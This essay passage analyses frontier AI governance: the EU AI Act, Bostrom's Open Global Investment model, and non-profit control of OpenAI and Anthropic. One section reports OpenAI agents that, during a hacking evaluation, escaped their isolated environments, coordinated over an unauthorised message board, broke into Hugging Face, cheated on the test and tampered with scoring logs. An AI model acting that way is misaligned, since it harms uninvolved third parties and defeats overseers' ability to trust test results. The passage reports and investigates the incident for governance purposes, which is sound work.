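The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets out developers' duties in a published law. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

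The European Commission enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Act is less strict before release than the American system has been in practice. Developers give the Commission some safety information in confidence, but anyone can read the duties and find out who is supposed to enforce them. That makes the European system better suited to premise 4, that an institution can take on risk in a way the public can see.

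### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly isolated computing environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

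OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents were responsible for the break-in. The government's framework could not have prevented it, because officials had not finished the framework and because it concerns models that a company plans to release, not internal tests.

Greenblatt, from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI with two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. This matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

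The investigators depended on OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR stated that any redactions important to the conclusions were noted in the report. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official air-crash investigators. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents and to let officials investigate them.

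Part of the burden fell on Hugging Face, which had to deal with an attack from a test it had no part in. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this claim some support, reporting that METR had documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. But a company could expect agents to cheat without expecting hundreds of them to attack another company together. In OpenAI's favour, the company disclosed the break-in and let outsiders examine it. Companies may become less open if their disclosures lead to lawsuits.

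### The dismissed researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

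Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the evidence. An AI company has good reason to protect some secrets, since a leak could help thieves or rivals. But outside evaluators need staff to speak frankly, and the researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Even if OpenAI was right about its rules, employees at other companies may now tell evaluators less.

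A law could reduce this problem by specifying what staff may tell an evaluator. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to public authorities or within their company, but it does not clearly protect staff who talk to a private organisation such as METR.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping companies in charge but spreading their ownership around the world. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments in many countries. Each company's home government would set safety rules and could block dangerous models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. To make that promise more credible, the company could put some of its data centers abroad.

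Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation by the United States, which has only 4.2 percent of the world's people. To compare the two, he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be:

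1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the figure for the world's ownership of shares at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

The comparison depends on treating shares as a fair measure of influence. Among Americans, nationalisation would be more equal, at least in principle, because every citizen has one vote, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares. Bostrom's design also allows special shares with up to 1,000 votes each. Founders who held 1 percent of a company's shares in that form would have about 91 percent of the votes if all other shares carried one vote each. He offers the number only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less under realistic alternatives.

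Bostrom makes a stronger case for the model's feasibility. It needs no treaty and little public money, and it uses property and company law that investors already understand. Existing developers would resist it less than nationalisation. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 moved the industry closer to this model. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments with a share of the profits would feel less need to race, though he doesn't expect rivals such as China to give up their own projects.

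The June order against Anthropic shows why foreign investors might doubt the arrangement. Foreign customers lost access to Fable overnight, and owning shares would not have restored it. President Macron of France warned that month that such a "switch" could damage both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

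Protecting investors could also make the company harder to control. Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so they will oppose a government seizure, but the same people could oppose an expensive safety rule. He proposes that foreign governments might jointly hold the means to shut down data centers if the United States broke its promises. That could deter a greedy government, but also one with good reason to take over a reckless company. Bostrom also recognises that AI may advance too quickly for ordinary regulation. He suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to watch it continuously, so the model might need much closer government involvement than its name implies.

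### Whether people would trust the company or its overseer

A company can take on most of the burdens of a responsible developer, but it cannot be politically accountable, because voters cannot remove its directors, only the politicians who decide how strictly to supervise it.

Just Security reported that before Trump signed his order, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Many patients take medicines from companies they know nothing about, partly because they expect the Food and Drug Administration to have checked the drugs. If AI worked the same way, a company could develop models safely even if the public never trusted it much. People would mainly trust the overseer, as in the rival proposal of private developers under a trusted regulator.

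American officials have not yet earned that trust. CBS News found that nearly two thirds of Americans thought government policy probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, but to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court. Published thresholds and official investigations of serious incidents would also help. These changes would let people judge the overseer by its record and let careful companies show that they had met a standard they did not write.

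## Non-profits as developers or controllers

A non-profit has no shareholders, so no owner gets richer when it skimps on safety. That might make it a more trustworthy developer than a company. But frontier AI has cost far more than donors have been willing to give, and the main role of non-profits has become controlling companies that raise money from investors. OpenAI works this way, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement. In both cases, people with money at stake have ways to limit the power of those who control the company.

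### Why a ban on sharing profits might create trust

In 1980 the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits exist partly because buyers sometimes can't tell whether they are getting what they paid for, a problem he called contract failure. Suppose a woman pays a nursing home to look after her father, who has dementia. He can't tell her how well the staff treat him, and she can't be there to check. The owner of a commercial home could halve the staff and keep the savings. A non-profit home may also make a surplus, but the law forbids it to pay that surplus out to the people who run it. She has a reason to prefer the non-profit home because its manager has less to gain by cheating her.

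*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) applied the same reasoning to people who pay for something that goes to somebody else, such as a donor who funds food aid abroad and never sees whether it arrives.

Other scholars doubt how far the theory extends. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory helps explain non-profits that serve donors but not those that serve customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and calls it a mistake to compare what the two kinds of manager would gain from cheating without also comparing what they could lose. If families discover the neglect, the owner of a commercial home loses years of future profit, while a salaried manager might only have to find another job.

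The theory only partly fits AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can't judge the answer, much as the daughter can't judge her father's care. But many of the people AI could harm are not customers. If a criminal used a model to make a pathogen, most of the victims would never have chosen the model's developer. Customers might buy a model that endangered only other people, and a non-profit that depended on sales would have to please those customers too.

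Developers also take risks for reasons other than profit. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety because they want to win, and they cut it further when they think a rival's victory would be worse. A non-profit convinced that its rivals were reckless could race as hard as any company, and a ban on distributing profits would not prevent this. Its researchers might also want the fame of being first.

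### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its board had no shareholders to answer to. Donors could stop giving, but donating gave them no vote. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations, and the cost of training competitive models was rising quickly.

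In 2019 it therefore created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and release of products, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, so the cap would have mattered only if the company was extremely successful.

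OpenAI's non-profit board controlled its subsidiary and could legally overrule every investor. But the subsidiary depended on Microsoft, which provided its computing power and invested more than $13 billion from 2019, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

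The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. It is disputed whether safety was the reason for the dismissal. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They never gave the staff a detailed explanation, and might have kept more support if they had. Even so, although no investor had a legal right to overrule them, the directors had to give way because the staff could take their knowledge to a company with the money to use it.

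### The conversion of 2025

OpenAI needed more and more money, and some investors made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. In 2024 the company planned to end the non-profit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to reconsider. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

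The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones, which made it easier to raise large sums, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

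The foundation's power comes from a special class of shares and from the conditions that the two states set. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company set out the main ones:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
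- The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk tests.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". An official elected in a state of about a million people therefore represents everyone on Earth. This political accountability is weak, but ordinary companies don't have it. California's attorney general can also hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major changes. The notice period doesn't give an attorney general the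 power to veto a change, so one who objected would probably have to sue.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that control by OpenAI's non-profit "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to in 2023, but it failed, which supports his broader point that the control is illusory. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that had opposed the conversion, said the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* defended the result as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry".

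The new rules give the foundation powers that its directors are poorly placed to use. Fried pointed out that nearly every director of the foundation is also a director of the company, so in a dispute they would mostly have to overrule themselves. The states required only two directors to serve on the foundation's board and not the company's. The foundation also has a financial interest in the company. If delaying a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research.

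Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, asked a court to undo the conversion, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt by Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, to sabotage a competitor. Whatever Musk's motives, the case is a poor sign for Hansmann's theory, under which donors have a reason to trust a non-profit only if somebody can enforce its promises in time.

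### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and could design the new company's structure from the start. They chose a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That status alone doesn't constrain a company much. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and a company can give up the status if its shareholders agree. A few much smaller listed companies also have it, including the glasses retailer Warby Parker.

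In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors and was due to elect three later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Kingston, a business ethics professor who followed its progress, noted that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. By the same account, the Trust had shrunk at one point that year to three members, whose expertise was in global health, foreign policy and economics. None specialised in keeping AI under control, which would make it harder for them to challenge the company's engineers. The Trust had five members again by November.

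Anthropic's share offering that month made the arrangement more complicated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
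| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes its own directors | No |

The Trust has less power than its formal right to elect a majority of the board suggests. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the Trust alone chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have most of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If the Trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the founders' three wanted to release it, the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted, would decide. The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to persuade the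 board to do it.

The Trust's powers are not permanent either. Before the offering, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the new terms that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the founders and employees have a very large one. The founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, though the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

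Public shareholders gained little formal power over the company, since the founders can outvote them. They may still influence it through the share price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it must keep increasing its sales or raise more money. A long delay for safety reasons would make both harder.

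In its defence, Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it warned investors that it may put that mission ahead of their returns. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the Trust will have more influence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company wanted to keep its "long-term flexibility" in case circumstances change. The company could use that flexibility to repair a bad design or to abandon a good one.

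### Controllers that investors can remove

Fried and Reiter compare both AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and share sales followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

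Fried thinks Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's because controllers who can lose their jobs will avoid provoking investors too far. Their caution would make conflict less likely, but it would also weaken the Trust when it mattered most. Investors would object most strongly to delaying a very profitable model, and trustees who backed down then would fail to protect anyone. Fried accepts that the arrangement is untested, and told Gioino that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

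Denmark has a longer record of non-profits controlling companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77 percent of the votes. In late 2025 it used those votes to replace most of the board because it was unhappy with the company's commercial performance. Ordinary investors have evidently accepted a powerful foundation for decades, but the case doesn't show that the foundation would give up large profits for safety.

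### Whether the public notices

Evidence that these structures increase public trust is weak and indirect. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with controllers bound to a public mission. In Verasight's June survey, most people didn't know enough about Anthropic's dispute with the government to have an opinion, so they are unlikely to know who elects its directors.

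People who did learn the details might not be reassured. "Non-profit" is a simple idea, but a trust that elects three directors and nominates a fourth, subject to a committee's consent, is hard to explain. Some would notice that the founders keep most of the other votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Boston 25 News that the publicity of being a listed company could be as powerful as the special governance rules, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to answer them.

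### Which burdens suit a non-profit

A non-profit without large assets can't pay for a large disaster. If the developer in the earlier example, which had a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, were a non-profit with $1 billion in assets, its expected payment would be only $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion). It would have even less financial reason to be careful than the company with $50 billion, and its victims would recover almost none of their losses.

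Most of the OpenAI Foundation's considerable wealth is in shares of the company it is supposed to control. A disaster that bankrupted the company would make those shares worthless just as victims needed the money. As a shareholder, the foundation would not normally have to compensate them from its other assets. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, partly on protecting society from the risks of AI, and that money could do more good before a disaster than after one.

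Non-profits can pay for failed research on a modest scale, as the Allen Institute for AI does, but they cannot afford it at the frontier. Even the Gates Foundation's endowment, about $77 billion, is less than a tenth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Non-profits are also hard to hold politically accountable, because voters cannot remove trustees who choose their own successors.

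Preventing harm is the duty that suits non-profits best. Refusing a dangerous release takes little money, and people who won't profit from the release have less reason to approve it. Non-profits would need their own experts, early access to test results, and protection from dismissal by anyone who stands to gain from a release. Their authority must also cover internal tests, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. A non-profit controller could refuse to approve a model until the company had bought enough insurance to compensate victims, since the non-profit doesn't have the money to do so itself.
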